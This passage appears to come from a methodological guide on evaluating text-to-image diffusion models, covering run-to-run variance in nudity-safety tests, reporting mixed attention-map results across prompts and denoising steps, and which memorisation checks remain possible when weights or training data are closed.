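Repeating an evaluation also shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Kil and colleagues ran three of their nudity tests three times, and their method's safety rate had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues report one fine-tuning run with a fixed seed, so it's unclear how much their 6 detections would vary between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 6 and 582 detections, but it could easily explain the gap between 6 and the 7 they report for a competing method.

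### Reporting mixed results

An average can hide two kinds of behaviour. Suppose 32 of 40 prompts have a slope of 0.9 and the other 8 have a slope of 0.1. The average is 0.74, which matches neither group. The team should report that the patch followed the body for 32 prompts and stayed almost still for 8, then check whether those 8 have something in common, such as the wording of a stock-photo caption. The team could use the map for the first group and a detector for the second.

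The result may also depend on the denoising step. Kil and colleagues tracked one prompt that combined nudity and violence. Of the places where both kinds of map were active, their method assigned 98.5% to nudity at step 10 but only 24.0% at step 30. A report should therefore give the steps, layers and heads behind each map. It should also separate tests the team could not run from tests the map failed.

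### When the weights or training data are closed

If the weights are open but the training data are not, the team can run every step except the search of the training data for near-copies. It can search public collections and the web instead. A match there would support copying, but finding none would be weak evidence against it, because the source might be in the undisclosed data. The team can also look for signs of stored content in the denoiser's behaviour using the curvature and row-sum maps, which require the weights but not the training pictures.

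If the weights are closed, the team can't make the attention map, measure its slope, silence heads or insert features. It can still generate many pictures and check whether the same figure keeps appearing in the same place. If the service lets users fix the seed, the team can change the word and keep the noise, but it usually can't shift the noise. These tests apply only to the pictures. If the company supplies a heatmap with each picture, outsiders can check whether it matches the visible body, but testing whether the parts of the network behind the heatmap helped to put the body there requires access to the weights.
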